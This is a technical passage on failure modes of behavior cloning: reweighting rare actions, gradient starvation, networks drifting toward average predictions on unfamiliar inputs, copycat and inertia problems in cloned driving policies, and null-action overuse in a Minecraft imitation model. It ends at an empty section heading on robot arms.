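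These differences may mostly be differences in learning speed. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon's advantage on rare image classes was largest early in training. In the paper's linear analysis, gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution as an idealized version of Muon. None of these experiments involved policies cloned from people, so it is unclear how much changing the optimizer would help with rare human actions.

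At the start of training, a network may have learned only how common each answer is. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that deep linear networks with bias terms (learned constants added to a layer's output) go through such a phase. They also observed it in image-recognition networks and in people who spent three days learning a categorization task. At this stage, a network learning from the supervisor would predict "stop" with 4% probability everywhere, with or without the sign.

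### What reweighting does to the predictions

A common remedy is to count rare actions more heavily. Suppose training multiplies the loss on every recorded stop by w. Where the supervisor stops in a share q of cases, the average loss becomes

−wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and it is smallest when

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q).

The left side is the predicted odds of stopping, so weighting multiplies the odds by w. A weight of 24 gives the supervisor's 400 stops the same total influence as the 9,600 other decisions. With a perfect fit, the predictions change as follows.

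| What the model sees | How often the supervisor stops | Prediction with w = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign visible | 76% | 98.7% |
| Sign blurred | 30% | 91.1% |
| No sign | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Input never includes the sign | 4% | 50% |

An agent that samples from the reweighted policy would stop about 458 times in the 9,500 situations without a sign, where the supervisor stopped 20 times. In the last row, where the camera misses the sign, the agent stops at random half the time. Reweighting raises the number of the supervisor's 400 stops that it makes from 16 to 200, but also raises its false alarms from 384 to 4,800, because reweighting makes the agent stop more often without adding information about when to stop.

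Under greedy choice, the reweighted agent stops whenever the original probability q exceeds 1/(1 + w). The same threshold minimizes expected harm when a missed stop is w times as harmful as a false one. If the network is well fitted, moving the threshold to this value therefore gives the same decisions as reweighting. It also keeps the probabilities calibrated, meaning that the supervisor stops in about 30% of the situations where the policy predicts 30%. If the relative harm of the two errors changes, only the threshold has to change. Removing most null actions (recorded steps in which the person does nothing) raises the odds of every other action in the same way that weighting does.

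Reweighting is more useful when the fit is imperfect, because it then affects what the network learns. Kunstner and colleagues found that extra weight on rare classes could improve plain gradient descent, though they caution that it changes the objective. A developer can keep some of the benefit and correct for the changed objective by training with weights and then dividing the predicted odds by w. This correction is exact only for a perfect fit, so the developer needs to check the result against data with the natural frequencies.

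The effect of weighting also depends on whether the weights apply to actions or to situations. Suppose training multiplies the loss on all 500 decisions with the sign visible, including the 120 in which the supervisor continued. This scales both terms of the loss equally, so the best prediction stays at 76%. The methods that Parekh and colleagues compare weight situations, since they define each behavior by its situations. Such weights give the sign more influence on training without exaggerating how often the supervisor responds to it. But someone has to know in advance which situations matter, and the model has to be able to distinguish them.

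### When another cue predicts the action

Giving a situation more weight in training may still not teach the network the right cue if another cue also predicts the recorded action. With the log loss, the strength of the training signal from an example is one minus the probability the network already gives to the recorded action. For a choice between two actions, the signal starts at about 0.5. Once any cue has raised the probability to 0.99, the signal is only 0.01, so the network learns little about the other cues.

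*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs in which the dog pictures were brighter, and the network classified the animals by brightness alone. Whiskers and outlines were also visible, but brightness was enough to tell the classes apart. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can cause the effect. When the training points were shifted just enough for one feature to separate two classes, the network ignored a second feature that it used without the shift.

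A nearly perfect cue can have almost the same effect. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose color matched the digit's label in 99% of cases. The networks quickly became accurate on digits in the usual color but took much longer to improve on digits in the opposite color, especially with optimizers other than Muon. Only the 1% of examples in which color and shape disagreed required the networks to learn the shapes.

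In robot learning, the neglected cue is often the instruction. In *LangForce*, a robot model trained on camera images and written instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. A version trained without the instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, so the tasks hardly required them. Operators usually record one task many times in the same scene, so seeing a can next to an open drawer is enough for the model to guess the task. The same guess worked in testing because the test scenes closely resembled the training scenes.

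Despite this result, the model with access to the instructions may still have learned from them. In a second experiment in *LangForce*, the model learned to use the instruction when the training data made it necessary. On three parts of LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, each scene goes with one task, and models trained without instructions succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time. In the fourth part, several tasks share a scene, and the model trained without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model trained with them.

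The reason is that once the model has seen the image, reading the instruction can reduce the log loss by at most the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If a scene appears equally often with each of two tasks, that uncertainty is 0.693 nats. If one task accounts for 99% of the scene's recordings, it is only 0.056 nats. *LangForce* therefore recommends collecting more ambiguous scenes. It also proposes an additional training objective that favors actions from which the instruction can be inferred. This objective raised success on the 24 tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%.

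Testing whether a trained model follows its instructions requires changing them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three robot models new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. The table shows how often each model followed the new instruction and how often it carried out the task from training instead.

| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the training task |
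|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This resembles action collapse within each scene, with the training task as the dominant action. The models failed partly because they had little or no practice at the new tasks. But when Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from one group of scenes, average success at the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so the models could already do some of the new tasks but had been performing the familiar one instead.

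A model may learn the right cue and still act on the wrong one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where six robot models first closed the gripper. Five almost always closed it where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, although its internal attention to the object's name shifted to the new location.

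They then blocked parts of the π0.5 network. By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route by which the instruction helps to locate the object in the image reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised it to 64, so the direct route was evidently pulling the arm back to the old location. With the objects in their original places, blocking that route made almost no difference, and the model reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts, so a test in familiar scenes would have missed the problem.

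Zhang, Li and colleagues used this finding to strengthen the first route and suppress the second while the model was running, without retraining it. On a benchmark with moved objects, task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. So when a policy fails to respond to a visible cue, the network may still have learned it. In driving, the competing cue is often the driver's own previous action.

### Falling back on the average in unfamiliar situations

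A policy that responds correctly to the warning sign in every recorded situation may still lose that response when the surroundings change. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that on inputs unlike the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward a constant rather than becoming erratic, as researchers had long expected. That constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. This best prediction is the average of the training values for squared error and the marginal distribution of the training labels for log loss.

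They tested this on eight datasets: two of everyday images (CIFAR10 and ImageNet), one of household objects, two built to test new subtypes of known categories, and one each of skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred or noisy pictures, sketches of objects known from photographs, skin images from other countries and reviews by new users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training data. A score of 0.5 means it did no better than chance, and 1 means it could always tell them apart. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the best constant prediction, using KL divergence or squared error depending on the loss. The predictions were generally closer to that constant when the unfamiliarity score was higher.

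Kang, Setlur and colleagues attribute this to a signal that shrinks inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Training shapes the matrices to respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, until the constants largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction. Their mathematical analysis of simplified networks supports the claim that the signal shrinks, but it shows that the constant output matches the training average only if the examples nearest the decision boundary have typical labels.

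They also report exceptions. When images were altered to fool a digit classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant and its internal signals grew instead of shrinking. A network that estimated people's ages drifted toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that resembles a strong cue can evidently produce a confident error.

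If a cloned supervisor's predictions drifted toward the overall frequencies of actions in its training data, it would continue almost every time. This is troubling because a careful person might well take strangeness as a reason to stop. However, this prediction is extrapolated from image and text classifiers, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues leave imitation learning to future work.

Later research has narrowed the claim. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalization layers (which keep internal signals in a fixed range) can produce ever more extreme values instead of drifting toward a constant. A policy that outputs a raw steering angle could fail this way, but one that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions can't. The paper considers drift toward a constant more dangerous in one respect, since a plausible average attracts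 less suspicion than an absurd value. In language models, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that predictions move closer to the overall frequencies of words and word fragments as the model becomes less certain, and identified individual units that contribute to this.

### Choosing a cautious default

If a network tends to fall back on a constant prediction, developers can try to choose one that leads to caution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues showed this with image classifiers that could decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining scored 0. The network predicted the score for each option rather than the right class, and the agent took the option with the highest predicted score. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. The best constant prediction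 is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the agent declines when its network falls back on that prediction.

On four datasets, the score-predicting agent declined more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never declined, because no training image had "decline" as its correct answer. The two earned similar scores on familiar images, but the agent increasingly outscored the classifier as the images became less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues use the agent to show that two systems with similar results in ordinary conditions can have very different defaults; they don't present it as the best available method.

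The supervisor's default would depend on the scoring, as it did for the agent that couldn't see the sign. It would continue if a missed stop were penalized 20 times as heavily as a false one, and stop if it were penalized 25 times as heavily. This default reflects how often danger occurred in the recordings, but danger may be much more frequent in unfamiliar situations. The method also requires someone to supply the penalties, because ordinary demonstrations don't include them.

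Demonstrations alone can sometimes teach a cautious default, provided that the examples unfamiliar to the learner show caution. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a language model that already had broad knowledge, further on question answering. On questions it knew little about, the model fell back on the answers attached to training questions it had also known little about, rather than the most common answers in the whole training set. In one multiple-choice test, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C.

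They used this to teach the model to admit ignorance. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity, so it had not learned when to be cautious.

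The model's familiarity with a situation is what matters, and it may differ from the person's. A supervisor who has seen a rare fault many times may confidently let the process run, although the model has almost no basis for recognizing the fault. Recordings of such a supervisor would teach the model to continue in the situations it is least able to recognize.

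## Copying the previous action: evidence from driving

Drivers do the same thing for long stretches, such as holding the wheel straight, keeping their speed, or waiting at a red light. This causes two problems for cloned driving policies. Straight driving fills most of the recordings, and the driver's last action predicts the next one so well that a network can get a low loss while making little use of the road ahead.

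### ALVINN on a straight road

By 1990, ALVINN could learn to steer a converted van from about five minutes of a person's driving, as Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Its network, tiny by today's standards, took a 30-by-32-pixel image, passed it through five hidden units and produced a steering direction. It was trained to match the person's steering at the moment of each image.

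Pomerleau saw two problems with this. If training ended on a straight stretch, the network would receive a long run of similar images, forget what it had learned about curves, and learn to always steer straight ahead. And because the person kept to the middle of the road, the network would get no examples of how to recover after straying from it.

To supply examples of recovering from errors, Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to where the person was heading. To prevent forgetting, it trained on a buffer of 200 examples. Each cycle added 15 new examples, each replacing an old one with a similar steering direction. On a straight road, new examples therefore replaced old straight ones, and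 the curves stayed in the buffer.

NVIDIA's engineers faced the same imbalance in 2016 when they trained a much larger network to steer from camera images. They gave curves a bigger share of the training frames to counter a bias toward driving straight. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) rotates the planner's internal map of the scene by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to counter the same bias.

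ALVINN could also learn the wrong cue. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction. When it drove the other way, it swerved from side to side, because it had developed only weak detectors for the road and relied on the ditch, which was now on the left.

A single image shows little about what the driver was doing a moment earlier, so ALVINN could not easily copy the driver's last action. Networks that also receive the car's speed, earlier images or past actions can copy it easily.

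### How copying works

Suppose a recording contains 10,000 frames of city driving. The driver is moving in half of them and waiting in the other half, and switches between the two in 1 frame out of 50. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right in 9,800 frames, or 98% of them. The 200 frames it gets wrong are those where the driver responded to something, such as a light turning green or a pedestrian stepping out.

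The results are similar for log loss. A policy with no input has a loss of 0.693 nats per frame, because moving and waiting are equally common. A policy that receives only the previous action, and assigns a 98% probability to repeating it, has a loss of 0.098 nats. Copying therefore removes 86% of the loss, even though the policy has learned nothing about traffic lights.

When the policy drives the car, the previous action it copies is its own, not a human driver's. If it always takes the most probable action, a waiting car never starts and a moving car never brakes. If it samples its actions, it switches at random about once every 50 frames, regardless of the traffic light.

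Copying is hard to detect on recordings because the model still receives the person's previous action as input. The copying policy brakes almost exactly as often as the driver, so its rate ratio is about 1. Its recall for braking is about 98%, since nearly every braking frame follows another braking frame. The failure shows up only when we restrict the test to frames in which the action changes, where the policy's recall is zero.

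A network can learn to copy the previous action even when past actions aren't in its input. Low speed means the driver was probably braking or waiting, and two consecutive images show whether the car was moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem and looked for it in six simulated robots. Their clones received the two latest observations, without speeds. The demonstrators were policies trained by trial and error, not people.

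If the clones were copying their previous actions, their actions should be easier to predict from earlier ones than the demonstrators' were. This was true for all six robots. For a two-legged walking robot, the error in predicting the clone's actions was less than a fifth of the error for the demonstrator's. The robot tended to fall because one knee kept repeating its last movement when it should have bent. Some clones trained to control a running robot never started to move.

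*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough condition under which training favors a policy that copies the previous action. Suppose copying has an error of 1 whenever the demonstrator changes action and 0 otherwise, so its average error is the share of frames with a change. Training then favors copying over the best-driving policy the network can represent whenever that share is smaller than the better driver's average error. If the action changes in 2% of frames, copying has a lower error than a policy that responds properly to lights and pedestrians but whose error averages 3%, perhaps because its steering is slightly off everywhere. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't rigorous, because a third policy might drive well and also have a lower error than copying. One candidate is a policy that repeats its last action until something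 in the scene calls for a change.

### Cars that stop and never restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports the problem in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and calls it the inertia problem. A car standing at a red light stays still in nearly every recorded frame, so the network learns to associate low speed with no acceleration. The car it drives then stops too often and has trouble starting again.

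The demonstrator was a computer program with access to the exact positions of every car and pedestrian. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed to about 15 km/h for turns and stopped completely for any pedestrian closer than 5 meters. So human hesitation or carelessness can't explain the stalls. Because the demonstrator wasn't human, these experiments also don't show how well a clone would preserve a person's caution.

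The network received one camera image, the current speed and a route command such as "turn left". Codevilla and colleagues trained it with absolute error, which favors the median action. If the network can't use the traffic light, the median action for a stationary car is to remain stopped.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" tested its driving model on NoCrash, a benchmark it introduced, in which the car must finish a route within a time limit and any substantial collision ends the attempt. In the town and weather used for training, the car succeeded in 97% of attempts on empty streets, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, success fell to 90%, 56% and 24%. The model did better than earlier methods, including several with extra training signals.

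Most of these experiments used 10 hours of demonstrations. When Codevilla and colleagues compared training sets of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, 10 hours gave the best results in most scenarios. They also counted attempts that failed because the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least the last 8 seconds, and the share of such failures rose with the amount of data. The table compares 10 and 100 hours on empty streets. Timeouts are attempts in which the car ran out of time, including these stalls.

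| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather only | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town only | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The harm from extra data is concentrated in the last row. In a new town with familiar weather, more data reduced timeouts. When both the town and the weather were new, the 100-hour model also crossed more traffic lights on red, 78% against 64% for the model trained on less data, although in familiar conditions the extra data had lowered that figure from 47% to 27%. Stalling more and also running more red lights fits a policy that tends to continue whatever it is doing, rather than one that is simply too cautious or too bold. A network that failed to recognize the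 lights in new surroundings could also produce this pattern.

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety. All 100 hours came from one small town, so additional hours mostly repeated similar driving.

Their partial remedy was to train the network to also predict the car's current speed from the image alone. This requires the network to learn visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as free space, curves and the state of traffic lights, which the part that controls the car can also use. In the new town and weather, the change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still stalled.

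Driving behavior also depends on the random seed used in training. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their seed. In dense traffic, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other kept stopping when there was no threat. A team that trains a single model could easily conclude that its data produce reckless or timid driving, when another run would have suggested the opposite.

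### Causal confusion and attempts to remove the shortcut

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine introduced the broader term "causal confusion" in 2019 for clones that base an action on something that accompanies it without causing it. In their best-known example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes.

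Their remedy was to train policies that each rely on a different set of possible causes, then find the right set by letting the policies act or by asking an expert. When Wen and colleagues tested this method in 2020, it couldn't run on the two robots with the most complex observations, and on the other four it earned less reward than plain cloning with two observations. The method depends on first separating the observation into distinct factors, and they suspect this step failed.

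A cruder option is to withhold the history. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), the driving system ChauffeurNet randomly dropped the car's past motion during training. But the history also contains information missing from a single image, such as how fast the car ahead is moving. The more ambitious remedies try to keep that information and remove only what makes copying possible.

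*Adversarial removal.* Wen and colleagues' 2020 method trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that prevent this. The previous action is usually still the right one, so the method also gives the second network the current action. The policy then loses only information about the previous action that isn't in the current one. On the walking legs, average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator. In experiments with camera images, the improvement was not significant.

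In these experiments, too, held-out error predicted performance poorly. On a simulated hopping robot, a version of the adversarial method had about ten times the held-out error of plain cloning (0.0095 against 0.0009) but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a low held-out loss as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability, though the hopping robot result suggests that it isn't always necessary.

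*Keyframe weighting.* Wen and colleagues' 2021 method first trains a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. It then trains the driving policy with more weight on frames where that network is badly wrong, because the demonstrator was probably responding to something new. In dense CARLA traffic, this raised the success rate of cloning with history from 33% to 43%. A policy that received only the latest image and the current speed also reached 43%, so the method only undid the harm from adding history. When the researchers withheld the speed, which made history more useful, the single-image policy succeeded 9% of the time, plain cloning with history 26%, and the weighted version 37%.

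They also tried the standard remedy for imbalance, which gives rare kinds of action more weight, and success fell to 20%. One likely reason is that this gives more weight to rare actions rather than to rare changes of action. Most frames of braking follow another frame of braking, so a model that copies the previous action predicts them well whatever their weight.

Like weights on individual actions, keyframe weights distort the policy's predictions, in this case by pushing it to change actions too readily. This push apparently didn't outweigh the tendency to copy, because the weighted policies' actions were still more predictable from past actions than the demonstrator's were. With very large weights, some policies couldn't stay in their lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that the method could give high weight to recording errors, since these look like sudden changes.

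*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the policy into two networks. The first receives the image history and learns to predict how the action will change from the previous step to the current one, a task where knowing the previous action helps little. The second receives the current image and the first network's features, and chooses the action. Gradients from the second network are blocked from reaching the first, so training the second can't reshape those features to bring the shortcut back.

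In the CARLA recordings, the action barely changed in 68.8% of steps. Chuang and colleagues withheld the car's speed and compared the remedies in dense traffic, with the same town and weather as in training. Each figure is the average number of successes in 100 attempts.

| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Latest image only | 13 |
| Image history, plain cloning | 34 |
| Image history, earlier images dropped at random | 36 |
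| Adversarial removal | 31 |
| Keyframe weighting | 42 |
| DAgger (an expert labels situations the clone reaches) | 43 |
| Residual prediction | 52 |

They also tested directly for copying. They took frames in which the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, then replaced every earlier image with a copy of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The road ahead was unchanged, so a policy that responds to the scene should still drive. Plain cloning switched to stopping in 41% of cases, keyframe weighting in 23% and residual prediction in 16%, so even the best remedy left a good deal of copying.

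All of these experiments used artificial demonstrators. *GABRIL* (2025) records where a human demonstrator was looking, which an artificial demonstrator cannot supply, and uses this in training to steer the network toward the relevant parts of the image.

### How a benchmark hid the problem

Much research on driving uses recordings of real people instead of simulation. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded situation and plans the car's path for the next few seconds, and the evaluator compares the plan with what the person did. The plan never affects what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. A model that copies the previous action does well in an open-loop test because the car's speed and acceleration at every moment come from a competent human driver.

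nuScenes is a popular set of recordings for open-loop tests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of it is simple straight driving. They trained a small network without camera input, using only the car's speed, acceleration and heading ("ego status") and a route command. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two prominent systems that detect road users and map the road before planning. In the table, the position error is averaged over three seconds, and the last column shows how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road.

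| Planner | Position error | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

The network without cameras matched the full systems on the first two measures, which were the usual ones. It did worse on the third, which Li and colleagues introduced, because a planner that can't see the road leaves it more often.

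The last row shows VAD's results when Li and colleagues fed it blank images. VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its position error grew by only 9 centimeters. Li and colleagues call the effect on planning minor, which is fair for position but not for collisions. Collisions rose by almost two-thirds, so VAD had been making some use of its cameras.

Averaging over all scenes could even make a planner look worse for using information about the road. Li and colleagues built a simple planner without ego status and then trained it to map the road as well. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Only 13% of the test scenes involved turns, so the overall collision rate rose, and a team relying on that rate would have rejected the change despite the improvement on turns.

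In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the dependence on ego status by redesigning the network. In their system, AdaptiveAD, one branch plans from the scene, another also receives the car's motion, and a third component combines the two plans. Over all of nuScenes, which they say is about 75% straight driving, AdaptiveAD's average position error was 0.47 meters, against 0.61 for VAD. VAD's error rose to 0.91 meters on turns. AdaptiveAD's was 0.63 meters on a separate collection of turning scenes, so it seems to cope better when the car has to do something other than continue as before.

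Tang and colleagues also gave both systems a false reading that the car was standing still when it was moving. VAD's error rose to 5.54 meters and AdaptiveAD's to 4.08. Both errors were roughly nine times as large as before, so in relative terms the two systems did about equally badly, although Tang and colleagues present the result as showing that AdaptiveAD is much more resilient. In a closed-loop simulator, the false reading cut AdaptiveAD's success rate from 19.2% to 5.8%, and VAD's from 16.9% to 3.5%. AdaptiveAD had a clearer advantage when the false reading was an unrealistic 100 meters per second, with an error of 5.06 meters against VAD's 14.93.

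Sensitivity to a false speed is weak evidence of copying, however. A car moving at 10 meters per second covers 30 meters in three seconds, so any planner that relies on its speedometer will be far off if the reading is zero. The results with blank images are better evidence, because driving safely requires seeing the road.

### Whether scale cures copying

Wen and colleagues proposed in 2021 that copying the previous action is more accurate than a policy that responds to the scene if the driver changes action less often than that policy makes errors. This suggests that a larger network or more varied data can help by reducing those errors until copying loses its advantage. More hours of the same driving don't affect how often the action changes, so they help only if the network can still learn from them. Scale can't help if the input lacks whatever prompted the driver to act.

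Codevilla and colleagues' results fit this account reasonably well. Their extra 90 hours of recordings came from the same town, and networks trained on them stalled more often. A small network with eight convolutional layers learned little beyond standing still at traffic lights. A 34-layer network did much better, but a 50-layer one did markedly worse than the 34-layer one. Performance declined from 10 to 100 hours in networks pretrained to recognize everyday images. Networks trained from scratch mostly drove best with 100 hours, although they still drove worse than the best pretrained ones and also stalled more often with more data.

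This evidence is old and comes from small models, but video games now offer a larger test. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes Pixels2Play, a single model trained to imitate people playing many 3D games. It chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. Players often hold a key down for several frames, so the next action often repeats the last. When the model could see past actions, it scored well on recordings but played poorly. It played better once the researchers hid them.

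Hiding previous actions from the model can remove information it needs. In the racing game *Need for Speed*, a player can shift into gear at any point during the countdown before the race. A person who hasn't yet shifted becomes more likely to do so as the start approaches, but a model with no record of whether it has already shifted can't learn this pattern. Yue and colleagues called the model's play adequate without the action history, which they expected to restore once larger models and datasets reduced the risk of overfitting.

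In 2026 the same team published a follow-up, which *Game2Player* (2026) cites under the title *Scaling behavior cloning improves causal reasoning*. The team first dealt with copying by hiding information, and now regards scale as at least part of the solution. Showing that scale reduces copying requires a test that measures copying itself, as Chuang and colleagues did when they replaced the earlier images, and held-out loss does not do this. In the 2025 work, adding video in which a second model had inferred the players' actions lowered held-out loss considerably, but Yue and colleagues caution that such measures may not correspond to how well the model plays.

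Driving research from 2026 is less encouraging. *DriveMLP* (2026) notes that Diffusion Planner, one of the more expressive recent systems, scores nearly 10 percentage points lower in closed-loop tests when it receives more information about the car's own state. The information is accurate and relevant, so a planner that used it properly should do no worse. This shows that an expressive model can still rely on the shortcut, although the comparison isn't a controlled test of scale.

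*DriveMLP* instead uses closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the results of its own driving in a simulator. If the policy just repeats its previous action, it may never leave a traffic light, or it may fail to brake and crash. These failures happen during training, when the developers can correct them. *DriveMLP* reports that a small, simple network trained this way was substantially more robust to disturbances in its actions than leading open-loop imitators, and needed less data. Another system, RAD, trains in closed loop inside realistic reconstructions of actual scenes, with rewards meant to teach the policy what causes good and bad outcomes.

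Reinforcement learning removes copying by changing the training objective, but the new objective may not include everything the human driver did. Yue and colleagues note that game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning often behave very differently from people. In the simulator that *DriveMLP* uses, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. Slowing down to let another car merge has no benefit there, so training gives the policy no incentive to keep this behavior unless the reward covers it separately.

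## Doing nothing: evidence from games and robot arms

The null action, meaning no key press or mouse movement, is the easiest dominant action to count because input logs show exactly when it occurs. It is common because people pause, wait and take breaks. A clone that overuses it visibly stands still.

### Pauses in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to imitate people playing Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them. Most of their data came from about 70,000 hours of online video, which didn't show which keys the players pressed. They therefore recorded paid players' screens and inputs for about 2,000 hours, and used these recordings to train a model to infer the inputs at each moment from the frames before and after it. The policy then learned to predict these inferred inputs from past frames alone, 20 times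 a second.

People took the null action 35% of the time. Early in the project, the clone often took it in more than 95% of frames. At 95%, the clone acted about one-thirteenth as often as people did. Some of the gap may be because the clone got into situations that people seldom did.

Baker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting null frames from the training data. They compared unfiltered data with three filters, which removed every null frame, only runs of 3 or more, or only runs of 21 or more (about a second of play). Filtering generally raised the rate at which the clone crafted items, and removing runs of 3 or more worked slightly better than the other two filters. Baker and colleagues had already trained their largest models with every null frame removed, because early experiments favored that filter, and they lacked the computing power to retrain them. They trained each version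 in the comparison only once, so the small difference between the filters is weak evidence that one is better.

Very short gaps can be part of an action, which may be why keeping them helped. In Minecraft, a double click collects all items of one kind into a single stack. It is a press, a frame without a press, and another press. If the mouse is still, the middle frame is a null action, and deleting it turns the double click into one long press.

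A clone can also produce null actions that aren't in its data. One version of the Minecraft model, which predicted each key separately, often did nothing even though its training data contained no null frames. If players always pressed exactly one of 20 keys, each equally often, a model that treats the keys as independent would give each a 5% chance, so it would press none of them 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. A version that mostly predicted combinations of keys took far fewer null actions, although the two versions gathered and crafted about as much. Filtering the data can't solve this problem, because the cause is how the policy represents actions.

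### How 35% becomes 95%

An invented example shows how a modest share of pauses can grow so large. Suppose a player is always either acting or pausing. In each frame, an acting player starts a pause with probability a, and a pausing player ends it with probability b. Over a long session, the share of frames spent pausing is

a / (a + b)

With a = 0.07 and b = 0.13, the share is 35%. Suppose a clone starts pauses as often as the person does but is less likely to end them.

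| Chance of ending a pause, per frame | Average pause at 20 frames a second | Share of frames spent pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (the person) | 0.4 seconds | 35% |
| 0.065 | 0.8 seconds | 52% |
| 0.0325 | 1.5 seconds | 68% |
| 0.0037 | 13.5 seconds | 95% |

To pause 95% of the time, a clone has to stay in its pauses longer than the person does. If its pauses ended as quickly as the person's, it would pause only 88% of the time, even if it began a new pause after every frame of action.

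Small prediction errors can cause much more pausing. Halving the chance of ending a pause raises the average log loss on the person's recordings by only about 3%, but it raises the share of time spent paused from 35% to 52%. The drop in that chance to 0.0037 would raise the loss by about 40%, which a developer should notice on held-out recordings. An error that large may arise mainly when the clone acts on its own. Once the clone has paused for several seconds, its recent history resembles moments when a player had left the keyboard, so it predicts that the pause will continue. This is the same copying shortcut found in driving, except that the repeated action is the null action.

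A clone that always picks the most probable action gets stuck even when its probabilities are exactly right. A paused human player stays paused with probability 0.87, so a paused clone always chooses to stay paused and never restarts.

Real pauses are less random than this. Chopping a log in Minecraft takes 60 consecutive frames of attacking, and a player who paused at random with a probability of 0.07 per frame would finish without pausing only about 1% of the time. People mostly pause between tasks, which is when a clone has to decide what to do next.

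### Robot arms that never start

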